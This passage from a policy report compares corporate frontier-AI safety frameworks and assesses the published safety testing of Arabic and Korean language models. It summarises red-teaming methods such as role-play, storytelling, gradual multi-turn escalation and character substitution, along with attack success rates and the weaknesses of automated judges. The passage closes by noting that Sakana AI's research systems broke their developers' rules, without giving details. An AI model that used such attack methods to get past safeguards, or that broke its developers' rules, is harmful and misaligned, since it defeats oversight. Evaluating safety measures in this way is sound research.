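But version 2.0 drops the rules for severe risks. It has no scale for loss of control, no requirement to evaluate models every quarter or after a sixfold increase in performance, and no "do not deploy" cell, and it doesn't mention biological weapons. Naver says it will determine whether a service meets its safety standards, but it doesn't publish those standards or commit to withholding a service that fails. It explains why it moved towards services but doesn't list the rules it dropped, so readers have to compare the two versions to find them.

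Naver may still follow some of the old rules. The copy of the 2024 framework on its website names the AI Safety Center as the document's manager, so Naver has edited that file since March 2026. It is unclear from Version 2.0 whether the quarterly evaluations continue. If they don't, Naver, the only South Korean developer in this survey to sign the Seoul commitments, no longer has a published rule for stopping a dangerous model.

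### METR's nine common elements

In its December 2025 comparison, METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks that companies had published. G42's has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's 2024 version and Nvidia's framework each have five, and Cohere's has four. The table compares the two state-linked frameworks with the three leading labs' policies, using the versions METR reviewed. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

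| Element | G42 (2025) | Naver (2024) | Anthropic 2.2 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Biological, cyber | None | CBRN, AI research | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Weight security | Four levels | None | A set standard for dangerous models | Listed practices for "High" models | Recommended level for most thresholds |
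| Deployment safeguards | Four levels | Matrix of use and need | A set standard for dangerous models | Chosen for each route to harm | Written safety case |
| Halting deployment | Restrict if the required level is out of reach | Withhold until risks fall | Interim measures, or withdraw the model | Withhold "High" models until safeguards suffice | Withhold until reviewers accept the safety case |
| Halting development | Pause if the security level is out of reach | None | Pause training until security suffices | Halt at "Critical" until safeguards are specified | Continue only if risk is acceptable |
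| Full capability elicitation | Prompts, tools, further training | None | Tests without safety training | Version with almost no refusals | Added tools and software |
| Timing of evaluations | Throughout the model's life | Quarterly, or at sixfold performance | At fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | New or changed deployments that might reach a threshold | First release, then after material gains |
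| Accountability | Executive board | Board of directors | Named officer; outside review about yearly | Advisory group; chief executive decides | Internal governance bodies |
| Updates | Annual external review | "Continuously" | Directors approve; public change log | Yearly review | At least yearly |

The elements missing from Naver's framework weaken the ones it has. Without full elicitation, testers may mistake a model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge. A promise to withhold a dangerous model also offers little protection if someone can steal its weights.

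G42's perfect count is weak evidence of quality, because METR recorded only whether a framework contains an element, and a sentence can be enough. OpenAI defines two levels of danger in each of its three areas, while G42 defines one level in each of its two areas and leaves the next level to be written later. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks from the same 12 companies against much stricter criteria, and none scored above 34%.

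METR's count for Naver also applies only to the 2024 version. By the same categories, version 2.0 clearly keeps deployment safeguards, accountability and updates. It provides for evaluations before and after launch but sets no interval between them, and it has no evident condition for halting deployment. Version 2.0 would probably be counted as having three or four of the elements.

### A worked example: a model that helps a beginner make a biological weapon

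Suppose a developer wants to release a general chat model it has trained. With its refusals removed, the model can guide someone who has taken one introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon.

This seems to meet G42's biological threshold, but the threshold doesn't specify how much the model must add to what a beginner could find elsewhere. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and the Frontier Model Forum compares it with other available resources. G42's managers could argue that their model adds little to a good search engine, and no one could use the quoted wording to prove them wrong.

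If they accept that the model has crossed the threshold, it needs level 2 protection. G42 could then offer it through a monitored service if red-teamers can't reliably get weapons advice from it. If red-teamers can, G42 must restrict deployment but can choose how. If G42 can't protect the weights, it must pause further development. G42 would have to define the next threshold only after this process has started, so it would be writing the rules for more dangerous models when it already has a commercial interest in them.

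The in-depth tests might also be inconclusive. The framework requires G42 to find out whether the model has reached the threshold, but it has no clear rule for what to do if G42 can't tell. When Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that one of its own models would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons, it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. A rule to do the same would improve G42's framework considerably.

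Under Naver's 2024 framework, the outcome depends mostly on what Naver says the model is for. If Naver classed it as a general-purpose system with a high need for safeguards, it would not release the model until it had added enough protection, which is a clearer instruction than G42's "restricted". If Naver classed the same model as a specialised biology tool, it might release it to authorised users or put it in the "do not deploy" cell. Naver would first have to notice the ability, and its framework doesn't require it to test the model with refusals removed.

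Version 2.0 is weaker on this point. A general chatbot that threatens many lives seems to fall into the middle category, in which Naver sets safety measures suited to the service before launch. Naver might well withhold the chatbot, and its board could order it to. But if Naver released it, an outsider couldn't point to a rule that Naver had broken.

The US frameworks in METR's comparison would restrict the model more definitely, though they also leave room for judgement. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, the model would need the stronger deployment and security standards, or interim measures offering the same assurance. Otherwise, Anthropic would withdraw the model if the deployment protections were missing and delete its weights if the security protections were missing. It would not train equally capable models until its security was good enough.

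OpenAI would class the model as "High" and withhold it until safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk. It could keep developing the model under security controls, because only a "Critical" capability triggers a halt. The chief executive, or a delegate, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected upcoming models to reach the High level.

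Google DeepMind would require internal reviewers to approve a safety case before release. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company's policy also lets it judge its security adequate if it matches the protection that others give similar models, so the standard could depend on what competitors do.

### Changes to the US pledges

Since METR's comparison, Anthropic has weakened the clearest pause promise in the table. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. METR's index lists four later versions, 3.1 to 3.4.

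A serious argument for this change is that if a careful lab pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful labs may end up with the most capable models. But Anthropic's exemption would apply when several labs are close together at the frontier, which is usually the case. If all of them adopted the same condition, each could cite the others as its reason to continue. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

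Google DeepMind has also revised its policy. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out "Tracked Capability Levels" alongside the critical ones. The US policies are changing so fast that a developer whose policy matched Anthropic's in December 2025 might have a stricter policy than Anthropic a few months later without having revised it.

G42's rule that development "must be paused" if security falls short has no exemption for competition, so on paper it is stricter than Anthropic's current promise. The practical difference is probably small, because G42 is behind the frontier and may not come near its thresholds for some time, whereas Anthropic has already had to apply its stronger protections.

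No revision of G42's framework was publicly known by December 2026. Under the original timetable, governance and basic security were due in the first six months, and red-teaming and monitoring in the next six. Both periods had ended by February 2026, when the first annual external review was also due. A reviewer could have found the framework adequate as it stood, but it has no rules yet for anything beyond the first level of danger, so the thresholds would still need work before G42 trained a much more capable model.

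## Safety documentation of Falcon, Jais and ALLaM

G42's framework would most obviously apply to Jais, the Arabic model family that its lab Inception develops with the US chip company Cerebras and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The Jais developers have published an unusually full account of how they train the models for safety. Much less is known about TII's Falcon and SDAIA's ALLaM, and many of the available safety scores for those two come from the Jais developers, whose models compete with them.

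### What the developers report

The first Jais chat model had 13 billion parameters. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the paper that describes it, lists the rules its developers used to filter Arabic training text. They removed very short and very long documents, pages with too little Arabic, and leftover web code. These rules test for quality, so a well-written guide to making a weapon would pass them. The developers also filtered Arabic less aggressively than English because they had so little of it, about 55 billion tokens, compared with 232 billion in English. The same shortage would make it harder to remove dangerous material from the Arabic data.

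For safety fine-tuning, the developers used 21,936 English examples from SafetyQA, about 0.4% of their English fine-tuning data. They added 214,342 examples from HH-RLHF, which has a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, but trained only on the preferred answers. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) also traces the model's safety training to Do-Not-Answer, a collection of requests that a model should decline.

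*Jais 2* (2026) covers two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that the team trained from scratch, and includes a long safety chapter. *Jais 3* (2026), published three months later, covers six models of up to 375 billion parameters. The team made these by further training K2 Horizon, a set of finished models from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models. The team acknowledges that further training can weaken refusals, but the paper's safety table has no scores for K2 Horizon, so readers can't tell whether that happened here. Outsiders can make the comparison themselves, because the team released a saved copy of each model from every stage of training.

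Both reports ask people not to use the models for hate speech, misinformation or illegal activity, or for medical and legal decisions without human oversight. These requests aren't binding, because the Apache 2.0 licence on both families doesn't restrict use. TII went further with Falcon 2, whose licence includes an acceptable use policy, according to *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024). The policy gives TII a legal basis for acting against misuse, but TII can't see what people do with downloaded weights.

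TII's earlier paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), describes models of up to 180 billion parameters, which TII trained mostly on web text. TII also released a 600-billion-token extract of this web text. Researchers can search the extract for hateful or dangerous material, so it is a form of safety documentation even if TII didn't intend it as one.

In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) credit "extensive alignment with human preferences" with making their models perform better than larger, less well-aligned ones. Such training can teach a model to refuse requests, but it can also just make the model more fluent or helpful, so the claim is weak evidence about safety. The abstract of *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and Hao, 2025), a recent paper from the UAE, makes no safety claim. The paper presents an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and emphasises its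 results in mathematics, code and science.

In the table, a dash means that the point is not settled either way.

| Item | Jais (2023) | Jais 2 | Jais 3 | Falcon 2 | ALLaM (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Reported: quality rules | Mentioned without results: steps to reduce bias | Reported: separate quality rules for each source | – | – |
| Safety fine-tuning | Reported: 21,936 SafetyQA examples | Reported: about 252,000 examples | – | – | Reported only as general preference training |
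| Refusal training | Reported: Do-Not-Answer data | Reported: rules on when to refuse, by risk type | – | – | – |
| Guard model | – | Not found | Not found | – | – |
| Red-teaming | – | Not found | Not found, apart from an automated benchmark | – | – |
| Safety benchmarks | – | Reported: three | Reported: four | – | – |
| Use restrictions | – | Reported: list of excluded uses | Reported: list of excluded uses | Reported: policy in the licence | – |

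### How the Jais team trained Jais 2 for safety

The safety data for Jais 2 has two parts, one for recognising offensive language and one for answering risky questions. For the first part, the team drew on 30 public datasets and rejected those with noticeable labelling errors, which left 205,125 examples. It then applied a single set of labels that separates general insults, obscenity and hate speech, and divides hate speech by targets such as religion, disability and gender.

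The team turned each example into a question, such as whether a given phrase is offensive. A language model wrote the answer in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and explained what made the phrase offensive or acceptable. The same model also checked each label, and the team deleted the examples whose labels it rejected. After all the cleaning, 136,393 examples remained.

This check is fairly weak because the model saw the label before answering and may have just agreed with it. The examples also teach Jais to recognise and explain abuse, which is a different skill from declining to help someone who wants to cause harm.

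For its risky questions, *Jais 2* starts from the 13 risk types in the benchmark from *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*. Five are general, such as misinformation and malicious uses, and eight are regional, such as repression and controversial history. *Jais 2* splits the regional types into 25 narrower ones, for a total of 30.

A language model then wrote the questions and answers. The team told it to make the questions challenging or accusatory and the answers safe, and gave it separate rules for each risk type. An answer about a sovereignty dispute, for example, should avoid political bias and support peaceful solutions. If the model couldn't follow the rules safely and accurately, it had to refuse.

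This produced about 116,000 question-and-answer pairs, 66,000 regional and 50,000 general. More than half of the material therefore teaches Jais how to discuss subjects like elections, wars and government megaprojects. The general pairs cover five of the 30 types, including malicious use, which is the closest of the 30 to the dangers in G42's framework.

The team tested the models on the same benchmark that had supplied the risk types. It has about 5,800 questions. Translators adapted roughly 2,700 general ones from a Chinese dataset, and 22 native Arabic speakers wrote the regional ones. A language model marks each answer against a rubric. It marks regional answers twice, once from a government's point of view and once from the opposition's. Because the team built its training data around this benchmark's topics, the scores probably overstate Jais 2's safety relative to other models, even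 if none of the benchmark's questions appear in the training data.

The team also changed the rubric, whose first question for regional topics was originally whether the model refused to answer. After checking a sample by hand, the team concluded that the judge had marked many harmless answers as unsafe. It changed the question so that an unbiased answer that attacks nobody also counts in the model's favour, and it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge. The new question is sensible, since explaining both sides of a border dispute isn't dangerous. But the team doesn't give the sample size or the scores under both rubrics, so readers can't tell how much the change affected the results. Other questions in the rubric ask whether an answer confirms the country's own narrative, so a high regional score partly measures political compliance.

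Finally, the team tried a safety system prompt, which is instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The table shows the share of unsafe answers with and without it.

| Model | General questions | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B, no prompt | 19.2% | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Jais 2 8B, with prompt | 15.5% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Jais 2 70B, no prompt | 17.2% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
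| Jais 2 70B, with prompt | 12.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

For the 70B model, the prompt removed nearly all the unsafe answers on regional politics but less than a third of those on general questions. The prompt's wording probably explains the difference. The Arabic version instructs the model to keep its answers on political and cultural topics short and general, and to avoid naming any parties or viewpoints. The judge will rarely mark such answers unsafe. On general harms, the Arabic version has only a broad ban on information that could cause harm or break the law, while the English version names explosives, toxic agents and cyberattacks.

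Even with the prompt, the 70B model gave unsafe answers to about 320 of the 2,700 general questions. Anyone who downloads Jais 2 can leave the prompt out, and without it the 70B model did worse in all three columns than Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model less than half its size, even though Jais 2's training topics overlapped with the test.

### Scores in Arabic and English

*Jais 3* reports a more direct test of how the model handles harmful requests. The test used 1,254 Arabic prompts from AraSafe and 300 English prompts from HarmBench. Native speakers wrote the Arabic prompts in standard Arabic and several dialects. Both scores are the share of prompts that the model refused.

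XSTest checks whether a model refuses too much. It mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. A model that refused everything would score 44%, and one that never refused would score 56%.

| Model | AraSafe, refused | Regional safety, government view | HarmBench, refused | XSTest, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
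| Jais 3 7B | 92.4% | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1% | 83.4% | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| Jais 2 8B | 89.0% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 91.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 94.1% | 61.1% | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 88.2% | 93.3% | 55.5% | 89.1% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 87.8% | 93.9% | 70.8% | 90.0% |

Falcon-H1 and Jais 2 did poorly in English. Falcon-H1 34B complied with 44.5% of the harmful requests, and Jais 2 70B with 29%. In both families the larger model refused less often than the smaller one, which is worrying because larger models can usually give more capable help to someone with bad intentions. Both families did better in Arabic, but the two benchmarks contain different requests, so the results don't prove that the models are safer in Arabic. A likely reason for Jais 2's better Arabic result is that its safety data concentrated on Arabic.

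Jais 3 is much better at refusing in English, and its XSTest scores suggest that this isn't because it refuses everything. However, these results are for the model's high-effort thinking mode, and at least one other cautious behavior depends heavily on that setting. When Jais 3 can't answer an Arabic factual question correctly, it admits this in 68% to 84% of cases with high effort, depending on the model's size, but in fewer than 3% with low effort at every size.

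The scores for rival models are also less reliable than they look. ALLaM 7B refused 94% of the AraSafe prompts in this test, but *Jais 2* reports an AraSafe score of 45% for it. The two tests measure different things. In the earlier test, which produced the 45% score, the model had to label prompts as safe or harmful. Since 45% of the full set is safe, ALLaM did about as well as a program that labels everything safe. That result is relevant to using ALLaM as a content filter, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model would answer a harmful request.

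The regional results are harder to explain. Between the two reports, ALLaM's score from the government's point of view fell from 93.9% to 61.1%, and Falcon-H1 7B's rose from 84.8% to 93.9%. Both reports used models with the same names and drew on the same approach to political questions. The most likely cause of the shifts is a change in the questions, the judge or the settings. ALLaM scored higher than both Jais 2 models on this measure in August and far lower than both in November, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

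AraTrust, another benchmark in the Jais 2 tests, has 522 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as privacy, ethics and illegal activities. *SalamahBench* (2026) points out that this is fundamentally different from testing what a model writes in response to an open prompt. Jais 2 70B scored 90% on AraTrust but complied with 29% of the HarmBench requests.

### Red-teaming by people

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) was the most demanding outside test. It used 801 human-written prompts in Modern Standard Arabic on seven models, including ALLaM 7B and an older Jais model with 30 billion parameters, but not Falcon. The attacks ranged from plain requests to role-play, coded messages and conversations that gradually turned harmful. Trained human raters placed each answer on a four-point scale from safe to extremely unsafe.

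Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in Arabic, with 68% of its answers rated safe. ALLaM, a small Saudi model, came second with 58%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, a leading American model at the time, with 54%. But ALLaM gave unsafe answers to 70% of the attacks that used storytelling or role-play. Jais 30B gave safe answers to only 26% of direct, undisguised requests. There were about 88 of these prompts, so the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way, and the result would be poor even at the top of that range.

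The testers looked for the most unsafe response they could get and kept the prompt that worked best in each scenario, so these percentages don't describe what an ordinary user would see. About a quarter of the prompts concern respect for Islamic and Arab culture, while fewer than 6% (around 46) concern guns and illegal weapons, so the overall score is not mainly a measure of severe harm. The models had some of their largest safety gaps on the weapons prompts. When an attack succeeded, the answer was more likely to be extremely unsafe than mildly unsafe.

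The test isn't entirely independent of ALLaM, since M Saiful Bari is an author of both the ASAS paper and the original ALLaM paper. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the ASAS paper openly reports ALLaM's weakness against storytelling. A more practical limitation is that the models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't cover Jais 2 or Jais 3. The team tested the open 7B ALLaM, as the Jais developers did, so the results also don't cover the 34-billion-parameter version in Humain's chat app.

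### How far to trust an automated judge

Human raters are expensive, so most of the other tests use a language model to grade the answers. Abed and colleagues tested this approach in Arabic by comparing GPT-4o's grades with those of their human raters. GPT-4o was right about half the time and caught only about 22% of the unsafe answers. Around half of the answers were unsafe. If the accuracy figure refers to a simple choice between safe and unsafe, GPT-4o must also have flagged about 22% of the safe answers, which means it did no better than guessing.

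The Jais team reported the opposite problem, that GPT-4o rated harmless answers as unsafe. The findings are compatible because the teams used different questions and grading rules. They suggest that an automated judge can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on how testers set up the judge.

Newer judge models seem better but are still unreliable. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) tested seven models on 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The seven included Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, but no Falcon, Jais or ALLaM model. A person regraded 242 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them. The paper reports a kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, of 0.44. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of the answers.

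GPT-5.2 rated the seven models' answers unsafe only 0.2% to 4.6% of the time, far below the rates that the human red-teamers found. Part of the difference must come from newer models and from prompts that their writers hadn't refined against a target. But GPT-5.2's verdicts differed from a person's on more than a fifth of answers, so they can't reliably measure a failure rate of 1%.

*Jais 3* compares its English judge, a version of Google's Gemma, with other automated judges. It agreed with HarmBench's official classifier 98% of the time on that benchmark, and agreed well with an earlier GPT-4 judge on XSTest. These comparisons can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. Having Arabic speakers regrade a few hundred answers would have been more useful.

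### G42's framework and TII's pledge

In their safety sections, *Jais 2* and *Jais 3* neither mention G42's framework nor report results for its biological or cybersecurity thresholds. The tests of harmful requests don't show whether the models reach those thresholds, because they measure refusals rather than abilities.

This omission hardly matters for Jais 2. Its 70B model scored 38% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and completed less than 1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model can use a computer's command line. Jais 2 would probably have easily passed G42's initial screening, which compares a model's benchmark scores with those of a model already found to be below the thresholds.

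Jais 3 is much more capable. Its largest model scored 89% on GPQA-Diamond and 74% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 88% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 5. These benchmarks test scientific knowledge and command-line skill, which are useful for making weapons and breaking into networks, though neither benchmark measures the ability to do those things. G42 can no longer rely on its models being obviously too weak to need testing.

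G42 might still be able to clear Jais 3 at the screening stage by comparing it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese model that scored higher on both tests. If someone has shown that the Qwen model is clearly below G42's thresholds, and if these benchmarks count as relevant, G42 could explain the comparison in a paragraph. Otherwise, the framework calls for in-depth evaluations.

G42's framework doesn't appear to allow open weights for a model that has crossed a threshold, yet anyone can download all six Jais 3 models. This implies that G42 doesn't think the framework rules out their release. It may have tested the models privately and found them safe, or it may think the framework doesn't cover models its lab develops jointly with a university. In the second case, customers who rely on the framework should know that it leaves out the company's best-known models.

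TII signed the Seoul commitments two months before *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* came out in July 2024, but it has no safety framework. Its acceptable use policy for Falcon 2 can't take the place of one, because the policy restricts users, while the commitments require TII to restrict itself. For example, TII could ban all weapons work in its licence and still publish a model that is good at it.

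No Falcon model report is known to contain capability thresholds or rules for stopping a release. TII could meet one of its smaller commitments, to report publicly on its models' limitations, by publishing refusal rates with each model. For now, customers can consult *Jais 3*, which reports how often Falcon-H1 34B complied with harmful requests in English in a competitor's test.

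## Safety documentation at LG, Naver and Sakana AI

Unlike TII, LG AI Research publishes safety scores for its own models and explains which risks it tests for, although it did not sign the Seoul commitments. Naver signed them and wrote a framework, but its main model report is older than the framework. Sakana AI neither signed the commitments nor wrote a framework, but its researchers have described in detail how their own experimental systems broke rules.

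### LG's Korean risk taxonomy

LG bases its safety tests on a list of 226 risks called the Korea-Augmented Universal Taxonomy (K-AUT). LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) argues that existing lists are too Western to cover Korean sensitivities. K-AUT has four domains. Universal Human Values includes incitement to violence and encouragement of self-harm, while Social Safety includes misinformation and help with crime. Korean Sensitivity covers subjects such as disputed history and territory. Future Risk covers attempts to get around AI safeguards and, according to LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), loss of control over AI.

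Each risk has five criteria, and an answer that violates any one of them counts as unsafe. One of the risks is discrimination against North Korean defectors. LG's sample question is how the law should treat defectors differently, on the premise that they were never South Korean citizens. An answer is unsafe if it denies that they are citizens with equal constitutional rights, so a good answer has to correct the premise.

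LG bases its Korean Sensitivity criteria on the South Korean constitution, domestic law and established history. Those laws include the National Security Act, which bans some expressions of support for North Korea, so a model can lose marks for an answer that would be lawful in most other democracies.

### The KGC-Safety benchmark

LG turned the taxonomy into a test, the Korean Global Civic Safety Benchmark (KGC-Safety), which has 2,260 questions, ten for each risk. Four of the ten are plain questions, two use adversarial wording, two are conversations of several turns and two are multilingual. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, classifies each answer as safe or unsafe using the criteria. The table shows the percentage of safe answers when the models reasoned before answering.

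| Domain | Questions | K-EXAONE | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | EXAONE 4.0 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Human Values | 550 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 76.0 | 71.1 | 63.6 |
| Social Safety | 750 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 57.2 |
| Korean Sensitivity | 600 | 94.3 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 60.7 |
| Future Risk | 360 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| Total | 2,260 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 73.0 | 66.2 | 58.0 |

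K-EXAONE led gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by about 80 questions, nearly 50 of them in Korean Sensitivity. The two models tied on Social Safety, which is closer to what most people mean by harmful requests.

LG also ran WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful prompts, using a Qwen guard model to judge the answers. K-EXAONE answered safely 89.9% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 98.2%, so K-EXAONE failed more than five times as often. LG's ethics report lists the 96.1% among the year's main achievements but omits the WildJailbreak score. A customer who reads only the ethics report could easily conclude that K-EXAONE is the safer model, but LG's own results support that mainly for Korean subjects.

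K-EXAONE is also less safe with reasoning switched off. Its KGC-Safety score falls to 88.4%, which means it gives about three times as many unsafe answers.

The most worrying scores are for the 32-billion-parameter version of LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025), which came last of the five models. LG released it only six months before K-EXAONE. On WildJailbreak, it gave unsafe answers to 37% of prompts with reasoning and about half without it. People downloaded the model more than 500,000 times in its first two weeks. LG deserves credit for publishing the scores, though they would have been more useful to those people when the model was released in July 2025.

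### What the KGC-Safety scores leave out

LG wrote the taxonomy, the questions and the criteria for the benchmark it calls "independent validation" of K-AUT, so the validation isn't independent in the usual sense. LG's red teams worked from the same 226 risks, and LG used the weaknesses they found as training data. As with *Jais 2*, the developer's model, unlike its competitors, had been trained on the topics the benchmark covers.

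Ten questions are too few to judge any single risk. Even if K-EXAONE answered all ten safely, its true failure rate on that risk could be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence). The total score across all risks is much more precise, but a customer who cares about one subject, such as medical fraud or self-harm, can't learn much from it.

The benchmark also has no questions that test for excessive refusals, so a model that refused everything would violate few of the criteria and probably score close to 100%. XSTest, which the Jais developers used, would have detected this problem. LG also doesn't report how often people agreed with GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts. This matters because GPT-4o judged Arabic answers badly.

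Finally, KGC-Safety measures what K-EXAONE is willing to say, so it is no substitute for a dangerous-capability test.

### LG's red-teaming, training and oversight

LG ran red-teaming with its own staff and with outside specialists. The ethics report describes several kinds of attack in six languages. Some testers adopted a persona, others built up to a harmful request over several messages, and others switched languages or substituted characters to get past filters. LG found new types of risk this way and added them to K-AUT. These details are good evidence that the red-teaming took place. But LG doesn't name the outside specialists, and because it doesn't report how many attacks testers tried or how many succeeded, readers can tell almost nothing about how the models performed.

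According to the technical report, the last stage of K-EXAONE's training covers safety, chat and creative writing. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. LG scores them using fixed rules and a rubric, then rescales the scores so that the best answer gets +1 and the worst gets −1. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

This scale is relative, so the least harmful answer gets +1 even if every answer in the group is harmful. The method works best when the model already produces some safe answers. LG also trains EXAONE models directly on examples of rejecting harmful questions, which should reduce the problem.

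At LG, an AI Safety Task Force set up in 2025 does the practical safety work, and a committee of executives makes the final decisions on ethical issues. LG reviewed about 60 projects in 2025 and identified 219 potential risks. It completed 82% of the planned fixes and says most of the rest are unfinished because the projects were postponed or are still under way. This is decent evidence that LG has kept its promise in the Seoul AI Business Pledge to adopt internal risk management.

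Most of these 219 risks are ordinary, though. Data problems, including unrepresentative samples and possible copyright violations, account for 60%. LG is much more specific about copyright than about red-teaming. It checked 2,852 datasets whose licences appeared to allow commercial use and found that only 605 were usable for commercial AI training. A similar count of successful attacks on K-EXAONE would have been useful.

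### K-EXAONE 2.0

LG AI Research released its *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* in April 2026 along with the model, which handles images as well as text. Two South Korean ministries use EXAONE 4.5, one of them in a system for reviewing medicines, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Institute Releases Korea's Largest 75 Billion Parameter 'K-EXAONE 2.0'*.

K-EXAONE 2.0 followed in August. In *K-EXAONE 2.0 Technical Report*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that they enlarged the original K-EXAONE instead of starting again. The new model has 750 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active. LG AI Research's model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, reports a KGC-Safety score of 99.8%, or about five unsafe answers in 2,260. With so few unsafe answers, the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the model's, so KGC-Safety is no longer very useful for telling whether LG's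 next model is safer.

The card also reports results on a second benchmark, ROK-Fortress, which LG AI Research describes as a test of safety in geopolitically sensitive contexts. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5%, compared with 86.1% for Qwen3.5 and 47.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The original K-EXAONE scored 60.9%, although it had scored 96.1% on KGC-Safety. This gap is the best available evidence against relying on KGC-Safety. LG's announcement combines the two benchmarks into an average of 94.6% for K-EXAONE 2.0, which obscures the model's failure on about one in ten ROK-Fortress questions.

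LG leaves WildJailbreak, on which K-EXAONE had trailed gpt-oss-120b, out of the card's results, but refers readers to the technical report for fuller results. It reuses the original model's limitations section almost word for word. There, LG warns that answers may be biased, false or inappropriate, which is true of every language model and doesn't help anyone decide where K-EXAONE 2.0 is safe to use.

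LG also switched to an Apache 2.0 licence for K-EXAONE 2.0. The original K-EXAONE licence banned illegal uses, misinformation and causing harm, and LG could order a user who broke it to destroy every copy. Apache 2.0 contains no such rules. LG still tells users in the card not to engage in malicious activities, but it would probably struggle to enforce this because it isn't in the licence. The practical loss is small because LG couldn't see what people did with downloaded weights anyway. The change may even help outside red-teamers, since the old licence could have put them off by banning reverse engineering and attempts to get around technical protections.

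### How Naver collects safety data

*HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes the daily procedure of red-teaming more clearly than anything LG has published. A worker starts with a hazardous topic, such as illegal activities or professional advice, and a method of attack, such as role-play or a false premise. The worker then sends the same attack to several HyperCLOVA X models at once, scores their answers and writes a safe, informative answer to replace them. The conversation continues from the most harmful answer for up to seven turns. Naver uses the workers' answers for fine-tuning.

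Continuing from the worst answer is a good way to test how far a model will go once it has started to comply. The scoring is also sensible, because if two answers are about equally safe, the more helpful one gets the higher score, which should make the models less likely to refuse everything. One weakness is that two workers might grade the same answer differently, since Naver trains them in its ethics principles but also respects their personal views of what is safe.

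The report came out in April 2024, two months before Naver's safety framework, so it can't contain an evaluation under that framework. It is unclear whether Naver later tested any HyperCLOVA X model on the framework's quarterly schedule. The framework's 2026 revision deals mainly with services, so evidence of Naver's newer safety work may be more likely to appear in service reviews than in model reports.

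### Outside tests of LG's and Naver's models

KT, a South Korean telecoms company with its own language model, has tested models from LG and Naver. Wizwand's *Red Teaming on KT RAIC proprietary Korean red-teaming dataset* (2026) lists attack success rates of 54% for LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, 47.4% for Naver's HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B and 36.3% for KT's own model. The ranking deserves little trust because the results are second-hand and come from a competitor's private dataset, on which that competitor's model did best. But the EXAONE 4.0 result is consistent with the poor scores LG published for it.

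KT has also built a larger benchmark with Korea University that combines images and text. Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute* reports that KT used 14,135 samples to test 12 models, including HyperCLOVA X. The developers' program collects sensitive topics from Korean online communities, turns them into questions and images, and produces versions meant to get past a model's safeguards. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, bases its risk categories on international regulations, OpenAI's system cards and other sources.

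According to KT, an advantage of this method is that other countries could use it to build similar benchmarks without cultural experts. That would be cheaper, but a program could then label a question sensitive without anyone who knows the culture having to check that it is.

### Sakana AI's rule-breaking research systems

METR's December 2025 comparison included no framework from Sakana AI, which receives support through Japan's GENIAC programme. Sakana has, however, published papers and statements about automated research systems that did things their developers hadn't wanted.

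*The AI Scientist*

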